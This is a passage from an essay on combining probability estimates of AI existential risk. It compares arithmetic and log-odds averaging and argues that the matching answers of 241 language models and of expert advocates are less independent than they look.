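Suppose you give equal weight to the median researcher, at 10%, and an advocate at 95%. The ordinary average is 52.5%. Another method averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). If the advocate has weight *w*, the pooled odds are

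(1/9)^(1 − *w*) × 19^*w*,

because 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. With *w* = 0.5 this gives about 1.45 to 1, or 59%. With a tenth of the weight on the advocate, the result falls to about 16%, and the ordinary average to 18.5%.

| Estimates and weights | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 95%, equal weight | 52.5% | 59% |
| 10% and 95%, one tenth of the weight on 95% | 18.5% | 16% |
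| 10% and 99.9%, equal weight | 55% | 91% |
| 10% and 0.01%, equal weight | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.01%, 10% and 95%, equal weight | 35% | 6% |

The two methods give nearly the same result unless someone gives an extreme estimate. Raising one person's estimate from 95% to 99.9% barely changes the ordinary average, but it multiplies that person's odds by more than fifty, which raises the log-odds average to 91%. In the last row, LeCun's estimate of 0.01% likewise pulls the log-odds average down.

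If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, averaging log-odds also doubles the pooled odds, so the result is the same whether people update before or after their views are combined. The ordinary average of probabilities lacks this property. But averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities more influence, so someone can shift the result by moving from 99.9% to 99.99% without having learned anything. Since hardly anyone has good grounds for 99.9% or 0.01% on this question, the ordinary average looks safer here.

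The weight given to the advocate affects the result more than the averaging method does, at least in the first two rows. With the ordinary average, each additional tenth of the weight given to the advocate raises the combined estimate by 8.5 percentage points. A philosophical argument for giving a peer half the weight doesn't establish whether the advocate is a peer.

Averaging two estimates also makes sense only if both are about the same event, so an advocate's conditional 95% must first be converted into an overall risk.

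### When 241 opinions count as a few

Averages seem more trustworthy when many sources agree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question about extinction and disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

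Kauk doesn't take this apparent consensus at face value, because the models learned from overlapping human writing and their makers trained them in similar ways. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and they may have picked up the answer from people like Hinton. They probably didn't copy it from the latest ESPAI median, which is also 10%, because at least half of the models came out before AI Impacts published that result in September.

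Some differences between the models are harder to explain as copying. A typical model's estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk suggests that more capable models might understand AI better, but they could equally be better at reproducing what worried experts write.

Two matching estimates can justify a higher estimate than either one alone if they rest on independent evidence. Suppose two people both start at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each piece has multiplied the odds by 11. If the two pieces are independent, someone who learns of both should multiply the original odds by 121, which gives 121 to 99, or about 55%. If both people read the same article, the combined estimate should stay at 10%.

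Statisticians have a rough way to count how many independent sources a group is worth. If the errors of *n* equally reliable sources have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. At 0.9 it is 1.1, and even at 0.1 it is fewer than ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer, but a correlation near zero is hard to believe for models trained on so much of the same text.

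People share sources too. Sarma and colleagues find it reassuring that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier AGI, and describe these as independent methods. They are different methods, but the people who use them see the same product launches and read one another's forecasts. (Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report itself, under human direction, so some of what future models read about AGI forecasts will already be the work of earlier ones.)

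The advocates' estimates aren't fully independent either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote a 2018 paper together at OpenAI on using debate between AI systems to make them safer. Their warnings draw partly on the same conversations, so counting them as three separate discoveries of the danger would overstate the evidence. They have since reached rather different estimates, though, so they clearly aren't just repeating one another.
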